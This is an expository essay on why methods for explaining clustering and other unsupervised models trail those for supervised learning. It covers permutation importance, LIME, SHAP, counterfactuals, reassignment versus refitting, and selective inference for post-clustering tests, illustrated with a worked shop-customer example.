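# Explaining clusters and other unsupervised models, and why the methods trail those for supervised learning

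## Unsupervised models and the standard explanation methods

Machine learning builds models from data instead of hand-written rules, and it divides roughly into supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, every training example carries a label, the answer the model should learn to give. A bank might train such a model on past loans, each labeled as repaid or not repaid. The model learns to predict the label from the other recorded facts about the borrower, called features, and the bank can check the predictions against loans it held back from training. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm receives only the features, without labels, and groups the cases, compresses them or scores how unusual they are.

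Either kind of model can be too complicated for anyone to follow, and over the past 25 years researchers have developed methods intended to explain why a model gave a particular output. They designed most of these for supervised models. The methods for unsupervised models came later, are still fewer, and draw heavily on the supervised ones.

An unsupervised model usually outputs a cluster, an embedding or an anomaly score. Clustering divides unlabelled cases into groups whose members resemble each other by a chosen measure. An embedding represents a case, such as a sentence or a photograph, as a list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar lists. A single number in the list usually has no meaning of its own. An anomaly score is one number per case, and it is higher for cases that fit less well with the rest.

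Unsupervised models are often applied to people. Retailers sort shoppers into segments and send each segment different offers, medical researchers sort patients who share a diagnosis into subtypes, and banks flag account holders whose transactions look unusual. These people rarely learn which facts determined the result, and the analyst may not know either. *Interpretable Clustering* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a lender whose algorithm groups loan applicants by age, gender, income and credit score together. Even if the groups are well separated, it can be unclear which attributes separate them. The survey also mentions patients, who may want to know why an algorithm assigned them to one type of a disease and not another.

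### How clustering algorithms form groups

There is no agreed definition of a cluster, and the common algorithms differ largely because each works from its own.

In k-means, the analyst first chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k provisional centres, assigns every case to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of the cases assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between cases and their centres. The algorithm can stop at a solution that is not the best one, so analysts usually run it several times from different starting points. Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996) pointed out in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise* that each cluster lies inside a Voronoi cell, the region of all points closer to one centre than to any other. These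 cells have straight edges and no dents, so k-means cannot trace a cluster shaped like a ring or a crescent.

A Gaussian mixture model treats the data as a blend of several bell-shaped distributions, each with its own centre, spread and share of the cases. The fitting algorithm again alternates between two steps, computing the probability that each case came from each distribution and then re-estimating the distributions using those probabilities as weights. The result is a set of soft labels, which give each case a degree or probability of membership in each cluster (0.7 in one and 0.3 in another, for example), whereas k-means gives each case a hard label that names one cluster. *Clustering*, a guide in the official documentation for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes k-means as a special case of the Gaussian mixture in which all components have equal covariance, meaning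 the same spread and orientation.

Hierarchical clustering usually starts with every case as its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters until one remains. The merges form a tree, and the analyst gets a set of clusters by cutting the tree at some height. The distance between two clusters can be measured between their nearest members, between their farthest members or as an average over all pairs, and these choices can give quite different trees.

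DBSCAN, which Ester and colleagues introduced in the same 1996 paper, looks for dense regions. The analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A case with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of one another join the same cluster, along with their other neighbours, and any remaining case counts as noise. Clusters can therefore take any shape, and the analyst does not have to fix their number in advance. But DBSCAN and hierarchical clustering label only the data they receive, whereas k-means and Gaussian mixtures also supply an assignment rule, a function that places new cases in the existing clusters.

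### A shop and its customers

For example, a shop records two features for each of six customers: monthly spending, in tens of euros, and the average number of product categories bought per month. K-means groups the customers into three clusters.

| Cluster | Customers (spending, categories) | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) and (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| B | (9, 2) and (11, 2) | (10, 2) |
| C | (5, 5) and (7, 5) | (6, 5) |

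Members of cluster B receive premium offers. A new customer at (3, 4) spends 30 euros a month and buys from four categories. Her squared distance is 5 to the centre of A, 10 to the centre of C and 53 to the centre of B, so the shop places her in A. This assignment depends partly on the unit of measurement. If the shop counted spending in single euros instead of tens, spending would far outweigh the number of categories in every distance. The customer asks why she is in A and what would put her in B.

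### The supervised toolkit

If a supervised model had turned her down for the premium offers, an analyst could choose from half a dozen standard methods to explain the decision. These methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a model after it is built, without altering it. They are also model-agnostic, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs, not its inner workings. (Papers on clustering also write "algorithm-agnostic".) *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, explains that such methods sample the data, change the sample, collect the model's outputs for the changed data and aggregate them. A global method describes how the model behaves over all cases, while a local method explains why it gave one case its output. Several of the methods report feature importance, a number that measures how much a feature matters to the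 model's output, for all cases or for one.

Permutation importance, which goes back to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests (large collections of decision trees), measures how much a model's prediction error rises when a single feature's values are shuffled across cases. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a version for any prediction model as the error with the feature shuffled divided by the error with it intact. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature.

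Shuffling gives misleading scores when features depend on one another, because it creates combinations that never occur, such as a two-metre adult who weighs 30 kilograms. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) attributes these scores to the model having to predict for regions where it saw no data. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two features are exact copies of each other and have nothing to do with the outcome, and the model predicts the first minus the second. On real data the prediction is always zero and the expected squared error is 1. Shuffling the first feature stops the two from cancelling, so the error rises to 3. The feature therefore gets an importance of 2, although it carries no information about the outcome.

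Leave-one-feature-out importance, which statisticians call leave-one-covariate-out, avoids impossible combinations by deleting the feature, training a new model on the remaining features and taking the difference in error between the new model and the old. This requires another round of training for every feature, and the score describes the training procedure as well as the original model. In *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, another chapter of his textbook, Molnar predicts bicycle rentals from the weather and the calendar, and temperature is one of the two most important features. When he adds an exact copy of the temperature column and trains again, both columns score almost zero, because the model can do without either one as long as it keeps the other. A low score therefore means that a feature is replaceable, and the model may still use it.

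Neither score shows whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, but partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, does. One sets the feature to the same value for every case, averages the model's predictions, repeats this for a range of values and plots the averages as a curve. The average can hide differences between cases, as Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) showed in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. They simulated an outcome that rises steeply with a feature in about half of the cases and falls just as steeply in the other half, depending on the sign of a third variable. The partial dependence curve came out nearly flat, as if the feature did not matter. They proposed drawing a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves.

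LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a model's prediction for one case by imitating the model near that case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many altered versions of the case, collect the model's prediction for each, give more weight to the versions closest to the original, and fit a simple model to the results, usually a linear one with few features. Formally, they choose the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the original model f near the case, π defines what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity. In their illustration, a model predicts flu for a patient, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME's main weakness is its dependence on how "near" is defined. According to *Explainable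 Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the result varies with the size of the neighbourhood and how the case is altered, and it is unstable for patients who have few similar cases or are close to a decision boundary.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the gap between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction. Suppose a model gives loan applicants an average 50 per cent chance of repaying, but gives one applicant 70 per cent. The expected prediction would be 60 per cent if the model knew only her income, and 54 if it knew only her savings. Income therefore adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second (from 54 to 70), so its Shapley value is the average, 13. Savings add 4 points if they come first and 10 if they come second, so their value is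 7. The two values sum to the 20-point gap. With more features, the Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every possible order.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought this scheme into wide use under the name SHAP. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one contribution per feature, only the Shapley values meet all three of the following conditions. The contributions must sum to the prediction. A missing feature must get a contribution of zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are, its value must not fall. The number of feature subsets doubles with every feature added, so exact calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Their Kernel SHAP method estimates the values by weighted linear regression on a sample of subsets. In practice it usually treats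 the features as independent, so it again evaluates the model on impossible combinations of feature values. Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values over many cases to rank the features globally.

LIME and Kernel SHAP both produce estimates, and their errors can be large. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested them on a model simple enough that its true global importances can be computed exactly. Kernel SHAP's ranking got closer to the true one as the sample grew, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.72 at 25 samples and 0.87 at 500. LIME's correlation stayed at about 0.63 regardless of sample size, and its top ten shared roughly six features with the true top ten. The comparison is a little unfair to LIME, which is designed to explain single predictions, but people also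 use it to rank features overall.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of a case, as close as possible to the original, that would receive a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant whom a lender refused at an income of £30,000 but would have accepted at £45,000. They wanted explanations to help the person affected understand a decision, contest it, or see what to change to get a better result next time. The smallest change is not always the most useful, since some features are easier to alter than others, so they recommended offering several counterfactuals. Their definition holds all other variables constant and requires no causal knowledge. It describes how the model would respond to different inputs, not whether the person could achieve them.

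## What there is to explain when there is no label

### How far behind clustering is

LIME appeared in 2016 and SHAP in 2017. In *Algorithm-Agnostic Explainability for Unsupervised Clustering*, Ellis, Sendi and colleagues (2021) presented what they believed to be the first adaptation of model-agnostic methods to clustering. They shuffle a feature's values across cases, place the altered cases in the existing clusters and report the percentage that change cluster. They tested the method on five clustering algorithms, using artificial data and brain scans of 151 people with schizophrenia and 160 controls.

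Ellis and colleagues' claim to be first covers only post-hoc methods that work with many different clustering algorithms, and they knew of no earlier one. Algorithms that build readable clusters from the start, for instance with a decision tree, go back to at least 2005, and brain researchers were already training supervised classifiers on cluster labels and examining the classifiers.

Later papers still describe unsupervised learning as neglected in research on explanation. Scholbeck, Funk and Casalicchio (2022) wrote in *Algorithm-Agnostic Interpretations for Clustering* that this research "largely ignored" it, and Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues (2024) called it "largely neglected" in *Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models*. Downey and Ravi (2025) wrote in *Disjunctive and Conjunctive Normal Form Explanations of Clusters Using Auxiliary Information* that the area "has not received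 as much attention" as its supervised counterpart, and He and Allen (2026) called it "comparatively underdeveloped" in *Cluster LOCO*.

These statements are weak evidence because each comes from a paper that proposes a new method, and a new method looks more valuable in a neglected field. Almost any problem is also "underexplored" if defined narrowly enough. *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2025) uses that word for explaining one family of clustering methods, which represents uncertain membership with Dempster-Shafer theory. Slightly less depends on the claim in *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025), an engineering paper that remarks in passing that researchers "overwhelmingly" apply feature-importance methods to supervised models.

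Explanation methods for clustering probably lag behind those for supervised learning, but the few available counts do not measure by how much. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviews papers on explanation from twelve large conferences between 2014 and 2020, 312 of which introduced a new method. It sorts them by the explained model's task into classification, regression, policy learning and "other". Clustering has no category of its own, which suggests the reviewers found few such papers. But they also describe the thing to be explained as a "predictive model" throughout, which may have steered them away from clustering. When Hu and colleagues surveyed interpretable clustering, they knew of only one closely related earlier survey. Their tables list ten representative methods that build interpretability into the clustering and seven that explain a finished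 clustering.

### What goes missing with the labels

Permutation importance and leave-one-feature-out importance both measure lost accuracy. A clustering has no correct answers, so there is no error that could rise.

One can easily get round this obstacle by treating the original cluster labels as the correct answers and counting how many change, as Ellis and colleagues did. Partial dependence, LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations do not need this substitute, because they use only the model's output. But the substitution changes what the score means. A score based on prediction error depends on something outside the model, such as whether borrowers repaid, while a score based on agreement with the original clusters depends only on the clustering. He and Allen point out that k-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests, whether or not they mean anything. The features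 behind a meaningless division would therefore get importance scores too.

The form of the output causes a smaller problem. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that methods for explaining classifiers often need a continuous score and not just the final class. K-means, however, gives a hard label. Suppose the shop's new customer raises her monthly spending from 30 to 36 euros. Her squared distance to the centre of cluster B falls from 53 to about 45, but she stays in cluster A, so a method that receives only the label detects no change. The analyst can fix this by using the distances or an algorithm with soft labels.

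A deeper difficulty is that there is no single true clustering. The result depends on the distance measure, the number of clusters and sometimes on accidents such as the order of the data. According to scikit-learn, DBSCAN can place cases on the fringe of two clusters differently if the data arrive in a different order. If the shop runs k-means on its six customers with two clusters instead of three, the lowest total squared distance, 28, comes from breaking up cluster C. Its member at (5, 5) joins the two low spenders and its member at (7, 5) joins the two high spenders. The new centres are (3, 3) and (9, 3). The border between them is a vertical line at 60 euros, so the number of categories no longer affects which cluster a customer belongs to.

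Two different clusterings of the same data can both be valid. The purposes of clustering listed by He and Allen include compressing data, looking for unknown structure and confirming a suspected grouping, and a clustering that serves one of these may be useless for another.

Supervised models are not unique either. Many models may predict repayment about equally well while relying on different features, which is why Fisher and colleagues proposed studying a whole class of models at once. A post-hoc explanation concerns the model in use, and the existence of others does not make it false. Likewise, once the shop has settled on three clusters, there is a definite answer to why a customer is in A. But the bank can at least discard models that predict badly on held-out loans, and the shop has no equally direct way to discard a clustering. The shop therefore needs to justify its choice of three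 clusters separately, since explaining a single customer's assignment cannot justify that choice.

Hu and colleagues add that explanations are hard to validate without true labels. Labels help less than this suggests, because a label records whether a borrower repaid, not which features the model used, so supervised explanations also have no known correct explanation to be compared with. Of the 312 papers reviewed in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, 33 per cent supported their new method only with anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable, and 22 per cent tested it on people. Researchers often use models simple enough to read directly or artificial data whose structure they know, and both can also be used for clustering.

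Finally, analysts often cluster embeddings, whose coordinates have no names. An importance score for the 212th coordinate of a sentence embedding does not help explain why two complaints ended up in the same group. A similar problem arises when analysts compress ordinary features before plotting the clusters. Principal component analysis, the usual technique, replaces the features with weighted mixtures of them. Scholbeck and colleagues tried it on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and found that a plot of the first two mixtures neither separated the clusters nor helped explain what the original features did.

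Supervised classifiers can also take embeddings as input, so unsupervised models are not the only ones with nameless coordinates. In both cases, an explanation can use the original words or pixels, which requires first choosing a single number to explain, or it can use information from elsewhere. Downey and Ravi describe clusters by tags that the algorithm never used. For a cluster of images, an explanation might be that every image contains a baby, a bicycle or a dog. Such a description can be accurate for every member without showing which features the algorithm used to group them.

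### Placing a case the algorithm has not seen

Most of the model-agnostic methods alter a case and record the model's new output. A transductive algorithm has no output for an altered case, because it labels only the data it was given. Six of the twelve algorithms in scikit-learn's clustering overview are transductive, including DBSCAN, HDBSCAN and the hierarchical methods. To explain such an algorithm by altering cases, someone has to add a rule for assigning the altered cases to clusters. The table gives the rules described by Ellis and colleagues, Scholbeck and colleagues, and Spagnol and colleagues.

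| Algorithm | Rule for a new case | Origin of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | The cluster with the nearest centre | The algorithm itself |
| Gaussian mixture | The cluster with the highest probability | The algorithm itself |
| DBSCAN | The cluster of a core point within the radius; noise if there is none | Added, using the algorithm's own radius and distance |
| HDBSCAN | The place where the case would fall in the existing tree | Added by a software package |
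| Hierarchical | The cluster of the nearest case, or the cluster at the smallest distance | Added by the explainer |

Spagnol and colleagues call k-means transductive because placing a new case means repeating the algorithm's step of assigning cases to the nearest centre. That seems a reason to call it inductive, since the rule that produced the original labels also labels new cases. Scikit-learn accordingly lists k-means among the algorithms that can handle new data. The same goes for Gaussian mixtures.

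With DBSCAN, the added rule stays close to the algorithm's definition of a cluster, but it does not determine which cluster a new case joins if the case lies within the radius of core points from two different clusters. The HDBSCAN software package can locate a new case in the tree by assuming that the tree does not change. Its developers warn that the results may drift unless users store the new cases and periodically refit the model.

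The choice of rule matters most for hierarchical clustering, where the literature offers more than one. All the usual versions, cut at three clusters, divide the six shoppers into the same A, B and C as k-means. A customer who spends 35 euros and buys from four categories is nearest to the shopper at (5, 5), a member of C, so the nearest-case rule of Ellis and colleagues places her in C. Scholbeck and colleagues instead choose the closest cluster, using the algorithm's own measure of distance between clusters. If that is the average distance to all members, she is 2.63 from A and 2.72 from C, so she belongs in A. Both rules put the original customer, who spends 30 euros, in A, but spending five euros more would move her to C under the nearest-case rule and leave her in A under the average-distance rule.

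A more general remedy is to train a supervised classifier on the cluster labels and use it to assign new cases. scikit-learn's *Inductive Clustering* demonstrates this for a hierarchical algorithm. Spagnol and colleagues mention that many implementations assign new cases by their nearest neighbours, which is a simple classifier of this kind. They say they avoided these implementations because they did not want to force "unfounded cluster assignments". Some rule can always be found, so transduction does not make explanation impossible, but when the rule comes from outside the clustering algorithm, the explanation is partly an explanation of that rule.

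### Three different questions

The customer's question about why she is in A concerns one case, and the answer depends on which other cluster she has in mind. Her squared distance to each cluster's centre is the sum of a part for spending and a part for the number of categories. The spending part is 1 for A and 49 for B, and the categories part is 4 for both, so she is in A rather than B entirely because of what she spends. Compared with C, she is still closer to A on spending (1 against 9), but she is closer to C on categories (1 against 4). Both comparisons use the assignment rule, and without such a rule the question has no exact answer.

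A marketing manager may ask instead what distinguishes cluster B from the rest. Its members spend at least 90 euros a month, and nobody else spends more than 70. To find this out, the manager needs only the list of members, not the algorithm, and could also use facts that were left out of the clustering, such as who carries a loyalty card. Biologists do something similar when they cluster cells and then look for "marker genes" that differ between the clusters. He and Allen raise two objections to treating the result as an account of how the clusters arose. Features that differ between clusters are not necessarily the ones that produced them. And if the same data are used to form the clusters and to test which genes differ, too many genes will pass the test, because the algorithm has already grouped the cells so that the clusters look different.

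The shop's owner might ask why the customers fall into these three groups at all. A customer's distances and a profile of cluster B can't answer that. The groups depend on the choice of three clusters, the unit in which the shop measures spending, how the algorithm defines a cluster, and the other customers in the data. To find out how much each of these matters, one has to change it and run the clustering again. The two-cluster version of the shop example, for instance, shows that C exists as a group only because the shop asked for three.

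The answers can differ. Loyalty cards might distinguish B perfectly even if they had no effect on how it was formed. The members of A and B all buy from two categories, so the number of categories does not separate these two clusters, but it helps set the border between A and C. If an explanation gives one number per feature without stating the question, readers may assume it answers the one they had in mind.

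### Reassigning and refitting

Once a case has changed, there are two ways to find its cluster. Reassigning keeps the clusters as they are and applies the assignment rule. Refitting runs the algorithm again on the changed data, and the clusters may move. (The names in the literature can mislead. The pseudocode of Ellis and colleagues contains a step called "recluster", which in fact reassigns.)

Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate the difference with data that have two features and form three clusters. They create a grid of artificial cases by combining every observed value of one feature with every observed value of the other. When they reassign each grid point to the existing cluster it falls in, they get a map of the three clusters' regions. Running the algorithm on the grid instead produces clusters of visibly different shape and size, which is unsurprising because the grid fills the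 gaps that separated the original groups.

They defend reassignment because refitting after every change takes far more computation, and because algorithms with random starting points can give different results even on identical data. They also argue that small, isolated changes have a negligible effect on the clusters, and that the grid therefore exaggerates the problem.

Whether the effect is negligible depends on the size of the clusters. Suppose the shop's customer raises her spending to 83.75 euros and still buys from four categories. At (8.375, 4) she is on the border of B and C, with a squared distance of 6.64 to either centre. The shop now refits on the six original customers and her. If the refit places her in B, the centre of B shifts from (10, 2) to about (9.46, 2.67), and her squared distance to it drops to 2.95. The border has moved, so she is no longer on it, and the next customer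 who buys from four categories needs to spend only about 78 euros to reach B.

The refit could also place her in C, whose centre would then move towards her instead. The total squared distance is 10.43 either way, so the outcome depends on the starting centres. The starting centres can matter even for a customer clearly past the border. At 85 euros, reassignment puts her in B. But if k-means starts from the customers at (1, 2), (11, 2) and (7, 5), it assigns her to C in the first round and stops there, because C's centre has moved closer to her. Several runs from different starting points would normally find the better solution, which has her in B.

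Adding one customer to a cluster of 2,000 moves the centre by only 1/2,001 of the customer's distance from it, and Scholbeck and colleagues are right that nobody would notice. Their argument is less convincing for density-based algorithms, where one case can change the clusters abruptly. If a new case lies between two DBSCAN clusters, within the radius of core points from both, and has enough neighbours to be a core point itself, refitting merges the clusters, whereas reassigning the case to one of them keeps them separate.

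Changing many cases at once is also riskier, and permutation scores change every case. Scholbeck and colleagues concede that reassignment then does not necessarily predict the result of a refit, but they report one encouraging test. They ranked the 30 features of the breast cancer data (569 samples) by a permutation score based on reassignment, then refitted the clustering on a few features at a time. The clusters matched the actual diagnoses, which the algorithm had not received, in 92 per cent of cases with all 30 features, 89 per cent with only the four top-ranked and 52 per cent with only the four lowest-ranked. Here, the features that mattered for reassignment were also enough to rebuild nearly the same clusters. But this is a single dataset with two fairly distinct groups, so the agreement may not carry over to messier data.

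Refitting can also change the clusters' numbers, which are arbitrary. Cluster 1 may become cluster 3, so someone has to match the old clusters with the new. This is easy if the clusters have barely moved, but if one has split or vanished, as C does when the shop asks for two clusters, it may be unclear what it means to say that a customer "stayed in her cluster".

An explanation by reassignment therefore describes a fixed result. Scholbeck and colleagues accept this, saying they treat the clustering outcome as a model. Supervised explanations do the same: a bank trains its model once, and nobody expects LIME to show how training would have gone if one applicant had earned more. But the bank trains its model to apply it to new applicants, whereas many clusterings are never applied to anyone new. A medical researcher who reports three subtypes of a disease usually wants readers to believe that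 the subtypes exist, not that a particular border runs between them. The fixed result is the wrong thing to explain for that claim, because only refitting the clustering on altered or new data provides evidence about it.

If the shop computes its segments in January and uses them all year, the frozen rule determines who receives premium offers, so an explanation by reassignment gives the customer the information she needs. If the shop refits the segments every month, the same explanation is a forecast, and its reliability depends on how many other customers change their habits before the next refit.

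## Three meanings of "this feature matters to the cluster"

The shop's analyst will probably sum up the clustering in a sentence such as "spending matters to cluster B". That can mean that members of B spend different amounts from other customers (difference), that the algorithm's output depends on spending (reliance), or that spending is part of the real-world process that produced the groups (cause). Ordinary wording doesn't clearly separate these meanings. He and Allen write about features that "drive" the discovered structure and mean reliance, but a marketing manager could easily read "drive" as cause.

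### Each can hold without the others

Suppose the shop awards one loyalty point per euro. Members of A, C and B then collect 20, 60 and 100 points a month on average, so points separate the clusters as sharply as spending does. But points were not an input to k-means, so the labels cannot rely on them, and points result from spending rather than cause it. Points therefore matter only in the sense that they differ between clusters.

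For an example of reliance alone, imagine a shop that records how far each customer's weekday spending and weekend spending are above or below average. Among half of the customers, weekend spending rises with weekday spending, and among the other half it falls. A Gaussian mixture can find both groups because their distributions have different orientations. It places a customer in one group if the two numbers have the same sign and in the other if the signs differ, so reversing the sign of either number moves the customer to the other group. Yet each number on its own has the same distribution in both groups, so comparing the groups one feature at a time shows no difference. The cause might be something the shop never recorded, such as whether the customer's household keeps to a fixed weekly budget.

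A cause can also leave no trace in the data. A gene may switch on briefly in an immature cell, determine which type the cell becomes, and then switch off. If a biologist measures only mature cells, the gene is equally inactive in all of them, so the algorithm can't use it to separate the clusters, even though the groups would not exist without it.

### Why difference and reliance are only associations

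An analyst can compute differences from the recorded data and cluster labels, and can compute reliance from the data and the fitted model. Neither calculation uses information about what would happen if someone changed the feature in the world.

Suppose most members of B belong to the loyalty scheme and few members of A do. Joining may make people spend more, or people who already spend a lot may join because they gain most from it. Both cases could produce the same customer table, and therefore the same differences between clusters and the same reliance scores. But signing up the members of A would raise their spending only in the first case. To tell the cases apart, the shop needs an experiment or an assumption about why some customers joined and others did not.

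Reliance is causal in the narrow sense that changing a number the software receives can change the label. If the analyst enters 100 euros instead of 30 for the customer who asked about premium offers, the assignment rule moves her from A to B. The analyst can't infer from this how the customer would respond to a voucher.

The same confusion can do more harm in medicine. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) distinguish groups that differ in how an illness turns out from groups that differ in how much a treatment helps. A cluster of patients with a poor outlook need not benefit more from a drug than other patients, even if the cluster is clearly distinct.

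### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

Even the claim that a feature differs between clusters is harder to establish than it looks. Besides reporting averages, analysts usually run a significance test. This yields a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. But the test is not valid if the same data were used to form the groups, a practice statisticians call double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) traces concern about it to at least the 1940s and quotes Leo Breiman calling it "a quiet scandal" in 1992.

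The problem can be shown with one feature. Suppose a larger shop has 200 customers whose monthly spending follows a single bell curve, with a mean of 100 euros and a standard deviation of 20, so there are no separate groups. If the analyst runs k-means with two clusters, it splits the customers at about the mean, because that split minimises the total squared distance between customers and the mean of their cluster. The two halves of a bell curve have means √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above and below the centre, so the clusters average about 116 and 84 euros.

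Next, the analyst runs an ordinary t-test on the two clusters. The standard deviation within each cluster is only about 12 euros, so with 100 customers in each, the standard error of the difference in means is 12 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 1.7 euros. The observed difference of 32 euros is almost 19 standard errors, and the p-value is below 10⁻⁴⁰.

The arithmetic is correct, but a t-test is valid only for groups chosen in advance, which would practically never differ by 32 euros by chance. K-means formed these groups to be far apart. Any two clusters it cuts from this bell curve will differ by about 32 euros, so the difference is no evidence that there are two kinds of customer. More data makes the test more misleading, because the standard error shrinks while the gap stays the same.

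A feature left out of the clustering can still differ "significantly" between the clusters if it is correlated with a feature that was used. If the customers' ages have a correlation of 0.5 with their spending, the mean ages of the two clusters will fall about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 standard deviations above and below the overall mean. The gap of 0.8 standard deviations is about six standard errors, which is again overwhelmingly "significant".

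Finding the clusters in one half of the data and testing them in the other also fails, as Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) showed in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They clustered a training set, used a nearest-neighbour classifier to assign the remaining cases to the clusters, and tested only those cases. Across 2,000 simulated datasets without groups, the p-values were still far too small. In the bell-curve example, if the first 100 customers put the border at 100 euros, the analyst must still sort the second 100 by their spending, so those above the border will again average about 116 euros and those below it about 84.

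The problem is worst when the data contain no real groups. Neufeld and her co-authors simulated ordinary 90 per cent confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. When the data had no groups, only 37 per cent of the intervals contained the true difference. The figure was 86 per cent with moderately distinct groups and 91 per cent with very distinct ones, because the algorithm then finds the same groups almost every time. The ordinary test is therefore reliable mainly when the groups are so distinct that no test is needed.

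### Correcting the comparison

Selective inference uses the same data for clustering and testing, but changes what the test compares them with. Gao and her co-authors compare the distance between two cluster means with the distances that would be typical if the true means were equal, considering only datasets from which the algorithm returns those same two clusters.

To calculate this, they slide the two clusters together and apart along the line between their means, without changing either cluster's shape or moving any other case. Let d be the observed distance between the means, and S the set of distances at which the algorithm would still return the same two clusters. The p-value is P(φ ≥ d | φ ∈ S), where φ has the distribution the distance would have for two groups fixed in advance. Chen and Witten (2022) developed a version for k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*.

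In the bell-curve example, the two clusters touch. Sliding them together by more than a fraction of a euro usually moves someone across the border, and k-means then returns different clusters. S therefore starts just below the observed distance of 32 euros, which is not unusual among the distances in S. If nobody's spending were within 10 euros of the border, the clusters could move 20 euros closer before any label changed. S would then start far below the observed distance, and the p-value would be tiny.

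When Gao and her co-authors simulated 2,000 datasets without groups for each setting, their p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A 5 per cent threshold then gives false positives 5 per cent of the time. They also proved this for the case where the variance of the noise is known.

The correction reduces the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference. In one analysis, 107 female penguins were clustered by bill and flipper length, and four of the clusters were compared in pairs. For two clusters of the same species, the selective test gave a large p-value (0.59), as it should, while the ordinary test gave 0.004. But the selective test failed to detect a difference in three of the five pairs that contained different species, even though the clusters look well separated on a plot. Those clusters were close to the point at which the algorithm would have drawn them differently,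 where the test has little power. Neufeld and her co-authors cite a proof that confidence intervals of this kind are infinitely wide on average.

### Marker genes

Double dipping is routine in single-cell biology. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in each of thousands of cells. Biologists cluster the cells, then use marker genes to name the cell types. According to Gao and colleagues, a function in the popular software package Seurat tests for these genes without accounting for the clustering.

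They tried both tests on 600 memory T cells, a single cell type as far as anyone knows. Hierarchical clustering divided the cells into three groups. For the three pairs of groups, the ordinary test returned p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, while the selective test returned 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When they mixed 200 cells from each of three types, the clusters matched the types almost exactly and both tests found overwhelming evidence of differences between the clusters.

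This test compares all genes at once, so it does not identify markers. Chen and Gao (2023), in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, extended it to one gene at a time. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, had proposed a similar test, but it assumes that features are independent, and genes are not. In Chen and Gao's simulations, the ordinary test produced more false positives as the correlation between features increased, while the new test's p-values were again evenly spread. They then split 833 T cells of one type from one donor into four clusters. More than 60 per cent of 500 genes were "differentially expressed" according to the ordinary test, and almost none according to the corrected test.

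Cells with the same label only approximate a group with no differences. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) points out that cell-type labels show whether clusters match known populations, but not whether any particular gene truly differs. Some of the 60 per cent could be real differences among T cells, although hardly most. The paper extends the correction to clusters that a neural network forms in an embedding. In one dataset restricted to low-risk cases, it tested 100 genes for each of the six pairs among four clusters. Of the 600 results, the ordinary test found 126 significant and the corrected test found nine.

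### Newer tests and remaining objections

The earlier tests assume that the analyst knows the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. In practice, the analyst has to estimate it from the same data that were clustered. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026) shows that this is a serious weakness. On simulated data without groups, the ordinary test gave false positives in 85 to 100 per cent of cases. The k-means version of the selective test did much better, but its performance depended on which covariance matrix was used.

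| Test | False positives at the 5 per cent level | Real differences detected |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier selective test, covariance estimated within clusters | 16.1% | not compared |
| Earlier selective test, covariance estimated from all cases together | at most 5% | 18% |
| Earlier selective test, true covariance supplied | about 5% | 78% |
| New test, no covariance needed | 5.7% | 99% |

Estimating the covariance within clusters underestimates the noise, because k-means has already minimised the spread there. Estimating it from all cases overestimates the noise, because it counts any real gap between groups as noise. The new test avoids this choice by generating many rearrangements of the cases in the two clusters that preserve their overall mean and covariance. It reruns the clustering on each rearrangement and keeps those that return the same two clusters. The p-value is essentially the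 proportion of the kept rearrangements in which the clusters are at least as separate as in the real data.

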